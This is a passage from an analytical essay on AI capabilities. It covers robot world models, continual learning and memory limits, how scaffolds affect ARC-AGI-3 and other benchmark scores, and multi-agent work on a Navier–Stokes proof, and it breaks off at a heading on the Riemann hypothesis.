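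These routes are starting to merge. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes one system that puts V-JEPA's features inside a vision-language-action model and another that trains such a model to predict future embeddings. World-action models both predict video and choose actions. One, VPP2 from the Chinese company Robotera, predicts how the scene will change and then computes the robot's movements.

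The hardest practical test for a robot is working with objects and in homes it has not seen before. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its model π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, though it did not always succeed. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026) reports that VPP2 succeeded in 58.5% of attempts on real two-armed robots without extra training for them. That result comes from a research platform rather than people's homes, and the tasks differ from those in the V-JEPA 2 study, so the figures do not show which approach is better.

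Success rates like these are too low for most household work, because errors compound here too. At 58.5% per item, a robot would clear ten items from a table without a failure about once in 200 tries. At 94%, it would do so about half the time. A robot can try again after missing a cup, but not after dropping it. Lorica (2026) adds in *I changed my mind about world models* that commercial robots must also work quickly, and that engineers still have to assemble systems for perception, grasping and error recovery for each new use.

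### How far physical skill limits other abilities

The robot results support the skill claim well. By late 2026 language models had solved open mathematical problems, while robots still failed at a substantial share of simple tasks with unfamiliar objects. Robots have no body of physical experience comparable to the text on the internet. Their weaker performance may reflect a shortage of data rather than a permanent limit, since companies can collect more recordings and V-JEPA 2 needed only a few dozen hours.

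The same contrast counts against the body claim. GPT-6 Astra has no body, yet it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people typically need. Language models may inherit the results of physical experience from the people whose writing they learn from, but in that case the experience can be someone else's, and the lack of a body need not limit the model. If general intelligence includes everything that people can do with their hands, the body claim is true by definition, but the missing ability is then the one that the skill claim already describes.

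The claim about the senses is harder to assess. Leading commercial models learn from images as well as text, so their success does not show that text alone is enough. V-JEPA 2 also does not show that video is necessary for intelligence in general, because its tests covered only recognising, predicting and moving things. A direct test would be to train two systems with the same computing power, one on text alone and the other on text and video, and compare them on problems with no obvious physical content. If LeCun is right that most human knowledge comes from observing and acting, the system trained on text and video should do better even on those problems.

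Language models might also help build robots that they could not control well themselves. Lorica describes efforts to have AI do more of the engineering that each new robot application requires. A model that could write and test a robot's control software would not need to learn from text how a wet glass feels.

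## Memory and learning on the job

GPT-6 Astra kept what it learned about the ARC-AGI-3 games only in its notes and reasoning, so a new session without them would have started from nothing. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and two colleagues, mostly at Google, compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. They write that a model has only what it learned in training and what is in its immediate context.

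Critics say current models lack continual learning, which Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues define in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* as "the ability to acquire, retain, and refine knowledge over time". A commercial model with this ability would improve through use after release without losing earlier skills.

### Four places to keep information

A model's weights are the parameters that training adjusts. Its context window is the text it can use at once. Many scaffolds also let a model write notes to itself and search an external store, such as its own past conversations or a company's documents.

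| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Skills, habits and the gist of the training data | Until the next training run | Training, and the risk of damaging other skills |
| Context window | The exact text of the current session | Until the session ends or the window fills up | Memory and computation for every token |
| Notes | Whatever the model chose to write down | As long as someone keeps the file | Loss of everything left out |
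| External store | Documents and records of almost any size | As long as someone keeps them | The model must know what to search for |

Notes and stored documents affect a model only when the scaffold copies them into its context. A model can therefore use what it has learned only through its weights or its context, which differ greatly in how much detail they keep.

Patel illustrates this with Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The model has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for

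(70 × 10^9 × 16) / (15 × 10^12) ≈ 0.075 bits per training token

For each token in its context, the same model keeps 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, about 35 million times as much. This helps explain why a model can quote a contract it has just received but retains only the gist of most of its training data.

At 320 kilobytes per token, storing that level of detail for a context of about 430,000 tokens takes as much memory as all of Llama's weights. Patel estimates that an hour of video is around a million tokens, so six months of eight-hour working days on video would be about a billion tokens, or 320 terabytes. Newer designs store less per token, but they would have to store far less to make this practical.

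### How compaction works

Programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code often work for longer than their context window allows, so they use compaction. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise the session, removes the older messages and continues from the summary. If a 3,000-token summary replaces 180,000 tokens, for example, it is one-sixtieth of the original length. The model must choose what to keep before it is clear what the rest of the task will require.

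Patel complained in 2025 that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Repeated compaction makes this worse. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each summary, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten. A scaffold can save the full record in a searchable file, but the model will look there only if something in the summary prompts it to.

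### Catastrophic forgetting

The alternative is to keep training the weights after release. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model learns new tasks at the expense of old ones (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*).

A network with two weights can show the problem. Let its output be y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at 0. The first task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and training sets both weights to 1. The second task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects this answer, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now outputs 4 on the first task instead of 2.

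The network had room for both tasks, since the weights 3 and −1 solve them both. Training didn't find this solution because nothing in the second round depended on the first task. Mixing old examples with the new ones would fix this, but a large language model has too many skills to retrain them all after every small update. Developers can also restrict changes to the weights that matter for old skills, but this makes the model less able to learn new ones, which researchers call the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

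Updating a model for one user or company raises further problems. A week of one person's feedback is very little data for a method that normally needs huge amounts. Separate weights are also expensive to run, because a chip has to load the weights from memory to produce each token. When users share the same weights, each load can serve thousands of conversations at once. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a single user with private weights might need over 100 times as much computing capacity for the same work. Adapters, which are small add-on sets of parameters, would avoid much of this expense if they could hold everything the model needed to learn. Constant updates would also make safety tests before release less informative, because the model would soon differ from the one tested.

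### The saxophone argument

Patel made the best-known case for continual learning in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). After more than 100 hours of building tools for the podcast, Patel rated models at five out of ten on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, so language models should be good at them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

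1. People become useful at work mainly by building up context, examining their failures and making many small improvements.
2. A model that starts each session afresh cannot do this, and rewriting its instructions is a poor substitute.
3. So models will not replace most employees until they can learn on the job, even if they are better than a new employee on the first day.

To support the second premise, Patel imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students. The first student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying the instrument for the first time. However good the notes become, no student will play well at the first attempt.

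Patel thought that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sutskever agreed that learning on the job is an important problem.

The analogy makes resetting look worse than it is, because each new student is a complete beginner, whereas a model starts every session with all the skills it learned in training. A fairer comparison might be a series of professional saxophonists who each read notes on how a particular band likes to play, which would help them a great deal. The analogy also exaggerates the problem because playing an instrument depends on physical control, which is unusually hard to put into words.

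Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and judges whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. A developer could train a model to make this judgement. But most jobs involve many such judgements, often specific to one workplace. Employees learn them without a special training programme, and nobody is going to build one for each judgement so that a model can learn it.

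Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that the gap is one of degree. He suspected that people learn at work by noticing when something goes well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He also thought that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that other weaknesses held models back in most useful work. In programming, for example, the models of the time did worse than people who had only three hours, too little time for months of experience to matter.

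### Sutton and the stream of experience

Sutton's objection goes deeper, because he doesn't regard continual learning as an extra feature. "All learning is continual. It's not a special phase," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. What an agent learns is therefore only an approximation, which the agent has to keep updating.

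In the 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, argued that training on human data would not take AI much beyond what people already know. They wanted agents to learn from a continuous stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations, with rewards based on measured results in the world rather than a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant, for example, might follow someone's sleep and heart rate for months and learn which of its suggestions worked.

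Companies have adopted part of this programme, since reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks rewards models for results. But that training mostly takes place in artificial environments and ends before release. The big world hypothesis gives good reason to expect that a fixed store of knowledge will become outdated or prove incomplete. However, an agent could also record what it learns in its context or notes, so the hypothesis does not show that the weights have to change.

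Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. The algorithm keeps resetting a small number of little-used units in a network so that they can learn something new. This directly addresses the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn, which is a different problem from the loss of old knowledge. Nobody has shown that the method prevents forgetting in a large language model.

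### Whether long contexts and notes are enough

Many defenders of scaling think models can learn on the job without changing their weights. Dwarkesh Podcast gives a strong version of their case: if a new employee takes six months to become productive, a model could keep six months of experience in its context. The model may learn far less efficiently than a person during training, but the company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Nathan Lambert argued in the newsletter Interconnects that scaling existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

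Models can learn a surprising amount from their context. In Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, the model received a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, along with other reference material. It then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Patel's own experience also supports the optimists. When he wrote an essay with a model, he found its first few suggestions bad, but it began to make good ones after he rewrote them. He could preserve much of what it had learned by saving the rewritten paragraphs and supplying them at the start of the next session, without having to describe his taste.

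Models recall facts from long contexts less reliably than the size of their context windows suggests. NoLiMa, a 2025 test, hid a fact in a long text and asked a question that shared few words with it. The text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its official limit. Later models may well do better, but the problem has not disappeared. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that performance may degrade when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it offers users. Longer training contexts might solve this. Patel also sees the degradation as a sign that skills learned on short tasks do not automatically carry over to long ones.

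Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games is good evidence that notes and preserved reasoning can support fast learning within a task. But the games are too short and orderly to show whether notes would be enough over months in a changing workplace.

Notes work least well when the learner cannot put what it has learned into words. Dan Biderman, a founder of the memory company Engram, says in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that written notes are valuable, but that people also return to work each day with new intuitions about where to look. Biderman has a commercial interest in this view, though the macrophage example supports it. Even in that example, a model that can see images could store labelled slides externally and compare each new slide with them. It would take an experiment, rather than the saxophone analogy, to show whether this would match the biologist's trained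 eye.

### Moving experience into the weights

Test-time training updates a model's weights on the problem or material it is given. CompressARC, which trains a new network on each ARC puzzle, is an extreme case. For a model to learn on the job, the updates would also have to persist.

One candidate is on-policy self-distillation, which Patel explains in the same June 2026 essay. Two copies of a model have the same weights, but only one, the teacher, has the record of a long session in its context. The other, the student, attempts a task without that record. At each token, training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. In one common form, it reduces

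L = Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the task, c is the session record and y₁…yₜ₋₁ is what the student has written so far. KL measures how far the student's probabilities (the first term) are from the teacher's (the second). Suppose a model has learned during a week's work that a client wants prices in euros. With the record in its context, it gives "€" a probability of 0.95, and without the record, 0.1. Training raises the 0.1 towards 0.95, until the model uses euros without the record.

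The method needs no verifiable reward, and it gives feedback on every token instead of one score for a whole attempt. It also doesn't make the model memorise the entire transcript. But the student can learn only what the teacher has already worked out, and it can pick up the teacher's mistakes too. In this example, the update must also not make the model use euros for other clients.

Patel has a more speculative idea called dreaming, in which a model would build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, does something similar by playing dozens of imagined games for each real move. Patel thinks it would probably beat a human novice at an Atari game if each had practised for two hours, but an office is much harder to simulate.

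Behrouz and colleagues propose changing the network itself. They point out that a transformer's memory works at two extreme speeds. Its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, respond to every new token, while its feedforward layers, which store much of its long-term knowledge, never change after training. Their continuum memory system replaces the feedforward layers with blocks that update at different rates. One block might update every 100 tokens, the next every 10,000 and the last every million. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned, while the slow ones retain knowledge for longer. The network can therefore partly recover knowledge that a fast block has lost.

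Their test model, Hope, combines this memory with a component that learns how to modify itself. They tested it on learning a new language, learning new categories in stages, answering questions about new documents and finding facts in long texts, and report that the results support the design. These short tests of a proof of concept make it plausible that a network can keep learning as it reads, but they do not show that a model could spend six months in a job without losing other skills.

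In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan had a model edit its own weights directly. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that the 27-billion-parameter model was given its weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. It found an internal pattern that separated finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, then weakened that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Downes (2026) adds in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that models repaired deliberately damaged versions of themselves, and that larger models did this better. The result shows that a model can diagnose and correct one of its own faults, but helping a model finish its answers is quite different from teaching it something new about a workplace.

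### Learning in deployed products

The clearest commercial examples come from the programming company Cursor. Its Tab model, which suggests edits to code, learns from over 400 million requests a day by predicting which suggestions programmers will accept. Cursor also updates Composer, its programming agent. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report on a debate that Patel hosted in September 2026, Cursor tests a new version every five hours and releases it only if it has improved.

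These products show that deployed models can learn from use. They do not yet learn as an employee does, because Cursor pools data from a huge number of users to improve one shared model. As of June 2026, Patel knew of no product whose weights were trained differently for different users.

Smaller updates run into the problem that the two-weight network illustrates. In the September debate, Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, said that models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates, with either ordinary fine-tuning or on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better because it changes the weights less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, said that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, so companies train a new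 one. Millidge names a failure to solve continual learning as one reason why AI might not have transformed the world by 2036, though he thinks this unlikely (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

The three researchers in the debate expected the interval between new models to shrink from about three months to a week, then a day, and finally an hour. Hourly releases could give users much of the benefit of continual learning, even if no model learned anything after its release. They would help a company less if its methods weren't in the shared training data.

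### What Patel still found missing in November 2026

Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030, but he still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "it can't be my video editor". He now expects automated AI research to help overcome this limitation.

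An advertisement in the transcript of Patel's September debate suggests that the gap had already narrowed. It describes an AI agent that uses a file of his preferences to suggest edits and choose clips, one of the tasks that had disappointed him in 2025. The sponsor's description is weak evidence that the agent works well, and Patel's editors still do the editing. But it shows an agent using notes to do part of a job that he had used to illustrate the need for continual learning.

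Patel also lists the ability to master a new video game quickly as a key difference between people and current AI. Astra's results contradict this for the small, turn-based games of ARC-AGI-3. Commercial video games are longer and often move in real time, so his claim may still hold for them. Learning a video editor's job is the harder test, because success depends on one person's taste, and the feedback is sparse and arrives over months.

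## What a scaffold adds to a model

An agent can follow a file of Patel's preferences only because software finds the file and puts its text in the model's context. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of this software, called a scaffold, into six parts: supplying observations, building the context, running the control loop, carrying out actions, storing the state of the work and verifying results. An agent's score therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model. The paper examines 20 models that each had results from at least three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The median gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds was 13.6 percentage points. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in the same scaffold added 32.6 points.

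### One small game, part by part

Suppose a player has to cross an 8-by-8 maze to reach an exit. A guard paces through a cycle of six positions, and touching the guard ends the game. The player is told none of this. A model without a scaffold is given one picture of the board and has to write out the whole route at once. It may find a path between the walls, but a single picture does not show that the guard moves.

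| Part added | What the model can now do |
|---|---|
| Loop | Make a move, see the new board and discover that the guard moves |
| Record of past moves | Look up where the guard stood on earlier turns and find the six-step cycle |
| Code execution | Search all 384 combinations of 64 cells and six guard positions for a safe route |
| Checking | Compare each predicted board with the real one, and revise the theory when they differ |
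| Several agents | Have one agent study the guard while another plans the route |

The model still has to notice that the guard matters, work out the goal and write a correct program.

GPT-6 Astra did much the same in tu93, a real ARC-AGI-3 maze game, when ARC Prize gave it a sandbox (an isolated space for running code). It first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for the rules of combat, another for moving patrols and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. For longer games it wrote small software libraries.

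The sandbox was part of a scaffold that saves every action and every board to a file. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, measured what each tool for using that file added to GPT-5.5's score on the 25 public games:

| Tools available | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Reading the file | 23.1 |
| Plus text search | 27.2 |
| Plus Python | 38.3 |
| Plus writing and editing files | 41.2 |

GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% with all the usual tools but no saved record, so the record and the tools raised its score much more together than either did alone. The model's own notes mattered less. When the researchers wiped its other files after every call, its score barely changed with the record but fell to 19.9% without it.

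The record helped most in games where the current board doesn't show something important. In m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze. With the record, GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator of the game, searched it for routes of more than 50 moves and scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the record. In cd82, where the board shows most of the puzzle, it did well with or without the record.

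### Checks and teams

Scaffolds also need to establish whether the work is finished. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran small models in five scaffolds on tasks that required them to produce files. In 127 of 357 runs the model left none of the required files, and 85 of those runs ended with no sign of failure. Their own scaffold, Mingbird, runs six checks before accepting that a task is complete, but switching off all six made no significant difference to the average score at any model size. Removing a simple rule against repeating the same action had a much larger effect on the smallest model, lowering its score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

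Adding agents to a scaffold can raise or lower a model's score. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond the Model*, 2026) added parts one at a time to a minimal scaffold and tested it on ProgramBench, where the model must write a whole program that reproduces the behaviour of an existing one. Helper agents designed for this task, including one that compared the two programs' behaviour, raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points, while helpers with general roles, such as architecture design and test generation, lowered it.

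Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found a similar problem in machine learning contests. A single agent won medals in 56% of attempts. Three agents working in parallel won medals in 52%, and in 33% when they could broadcast messages to one another.

### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

ARC Prize's official tests of Astra did not include a code sandbox. ARC Prize uses two scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3. In the Standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The table gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games, in per cent, and the total cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars, as ARC Prize reports them:

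| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Provider Adapter was about 3.66 times as fast, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both scaffolds.

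Reasoning effort affected the score a lot with the Standard scaffold and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. The bottom row suggests that preserved reasoning explains only part of the Provider Adapter's gain. If "none" switches off private reasoning, there was little to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better handling of the long conversation may account for much of that rise. ARC Prize changed how reasoning was preserved and how the conversation was handled at the same time, so the results can't separate the two effects.

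### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

ARC Prize began reporting two scores after a disagreement with OpenAI. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI published its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The model scored 13.3% in the official scaffold, which discarded its reasoning after every move and cut off old moves. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argued that its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that deletes it understates what they can do.

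The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is uneven because Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on those games was 7.8%, compared with 13.3% on the public ones.

ARC Prize replied that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But it may have tested GPT-5.6 through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the common set-up was not neutral. Chollet then ruled out scaffolds that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every user of the provider's interface can switch on. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but accepted this as long as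 testers report the settings and the cost.

The rule stems from an earlier experiment described in *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the other public games. On a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that success with such scaffolds does not carry over to unseen games.

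The example supports the weaker conclusion that the Duke harness carried over to at least one new game, though not reliably, since TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had targeted. A better model later made BP35 less of an obstacle. With Fox and colleagues' scaffold, Claude Fable 5 averaged 97.4% over all 25 public games, counting the better of up to two attempts. Since the maximum score on each game is 100%, it must have scored at least 35% on BP35.

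Chollet's rule is fairly easy to apply, but it depends on where a scaffold came from, not on whether it helps with other tasks. Fox and colleagues' scaffold is a borderline case because they tested it heavily on ARC-AGI-3, yet it does little more than keep a complete record. It also helped on NetHack, a dungeon game that can last for thousands of moves. GPT-5.6's average best score over five episodes was 24.5% with the record and 13.5% without it.

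### Who deserves the credit

One view is that a model deserves the credit when it succeeds with tools, because people also think with paper and instruments. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet still understands accounting. By the same reasoning, a model that decides to write a maze solver, writes it and interprets the result has solved the maze. This is a good argument about ability in general, but tool use complicates comparisons with people on this test. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

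A scaffold can contain its designer's knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an extreme case, a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people made. A model inside it would contribute nothing. Most scaffolds are less extreme. One rival to Fox and colleagues' scaffold has a prompt of about 600 lines that tells the model to build and update a simulator of each game. It also supplies helper programs and images, and it scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5. Fox and colleagues' prompt has about 30 lines and does not ask for a simulator, yet GPT-5.5 often built one and scored 41.2%. Most of the rival's score therefore did not depend on its detailed instructions.

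If the scaffold contained the solution, a weaker model should do nearly as well in it as a stronger one. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% and Astra scored 99.9%. They played different games, but the settings alone can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Astra also solved many games in the Standard scaffold, so preserving its state mainly made an existing ability more reliable.

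Failure in one scaffold is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds around the same model on a set of software problems. The best scaffold solved 147 problems. Together the five solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. A tester who used only the best scaffold would have wrongly concluded that 37 problems were beyond the model.

A model's success in a scaffold does not show that it could have done the same work alone. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model can perform every step in a scaffold's procedure yet be unable to represent the whole computation. For example, a model might judge each turn in a maze correctly but lose track of which dead ends it had already tried. If a program records the dead ends, the model and program together can solve the maze even though the model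 alone can't.

### The bitter lesson as a prediction

In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat systems with built-in human knowledge. *SimpleEvol* (2026) applies this to agents, arguing that hand-built structure may help for a while, but simpler scaffolds leave more room for better models to improve the result. If this is right, the gain from a hand-built scaffold should shrink with each new generation of models.

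A scaffold can also be hidden from users and still be necessary. *ARC-AGI-3* forecasts that the best general ideas will move behind the providers' interfaces, as chain-of-thought prompting did when a technique first used on GPT-3 from outside became part of o1 through training. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-5.6's interface can start helper agents itself. This is much weaker support for Sutton than o1 is, because the scaffold still exists and the provider runs it.

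Hu and colleagues provide some of the clearest measurements of how much scaffolds help across model generations. They compared how well models fix real software bugs with larger scaffolds and with mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line. The table shows the larger scaffold's advantage in percentage points.

| Larger scaffold | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | +13.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | +5.5 (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
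| SWE-agent | +9.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | +4.1 (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| OpenCode | +6.0 (Qwen3-Max) | +2.7 (Qwen3.7-Max) |

The trend reversed on ProgramBench. Weaker models did not consistently gain from OpenCode, but Qwen3.7-Max gained 8.8 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that bug fixing follows a settled routine, which developers may also have trained their models on, while only a capable model can make use of a complex scaffold on more open-ended work.

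Brilliantov and colleagues found strong support for Sutton's view in machine learning contests. Letting a model read files and run code itself was the largest improvement they measured. Once it could, search procedures and teams of agents added nothing significant. GLM-5.2 won medals in 62.5% of contests with their simple scaffold, compared with 47.1% with the best specialised one. The weaker Gemma 4 31B did slightly better with a specialised scaffold, though the difference was within the margin of error. ARC Prize reports similar results from ARC-AGI-3, where the team in first place in June 2026 found that hand-crafted tools hurt its model's performance, and the third-placed entry scored best with its extra components switched off.

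Other results contradict a steady decline in scaffold dependence as models get stronger. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a prediction, made before data collection, that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. But on the harder questions in GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points, more than for the two weaker Claude models. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. Counting them as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points and makes Claude Haiku the most sensitive of the three. Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off, which probably made scaffolds with a separate planning step more useful.

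A scaffold can harm a weak model. In *DAR* (2026), a scaffold helped frontier models but lowered Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy on a numerical test from 34% to 11%.

These findings are consistent if a scaffold's value rises and then falls as models improve at a given task, because very weak models cannot use the scaffold and very strong ones hardly need it. Hu and colleagues saw this pattern in DeepSeek's models on fault repair, where OpenCode helped the middle generations most and helped the newest, V4-Pro, by only 0.6 points. Wang and Huang warn that such curves are easy to misread, because scores near zero or the maximum leave little room for differences between scaffolds.

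The bitter lesson applies best to scaffolds that tell a model how to work. A better model may not need instructions for searching a maze, but it still needs a way to see the board and retain what it has learned. The gains from providing these have not clearly shrunk as models have improved. Fox and colleagues' record added between 15.7 and 21.0 points for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. Retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 36 points for Astra at maximum effort on a different set of games.

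## Whether scaffolded agents suffice: new mathematics and open-ended work

Some defenders of scaling make the strong claim that language models of today's kind, with scaffolds and more training, can do any intellectual work that people do. A weaker claim covers only tasks where someone has said exactly what counts as success and results are easy to check. That includes proving a stated theorem, but not deciding which theorem would be worth proving or editing a video to suit Patel.

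The best evidence for the weaker claim came from mathematics in 2026, which also tested the older criticism that language models can only recombine their training data. The previous year's results were still compatible with that criticism. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought a specialist might have found any one of the results in a few months.

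### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made these equations the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The question is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time, even though viscosity tends to smooth the motion. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that smooth flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down.

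OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of C and D. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite. Rearranging the equation gives the force that such a flow needs:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u

Near the singularity, terms on the right become enormous. The hard part was finding a flow in which they cancel precisely enough to keep f smooth.

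The work began on 1 September 2026, after OpenAI's staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set an internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their groups. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and proved that the Euler equations can break down even with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

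The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or some 13 million each if they shared the work evenly. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that all 300 billion tokens from the wider effort would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

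By OpenAI's account, staff chose the problems, assigned the versions and decided when to concentrate on one problem, while the agents did the mathematics. Mathematicians elsewhere had also made progress by similar routes. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used an approach devised by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. With help from language models, they proved in August that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before it became public, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

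### The Riemann hypothesis

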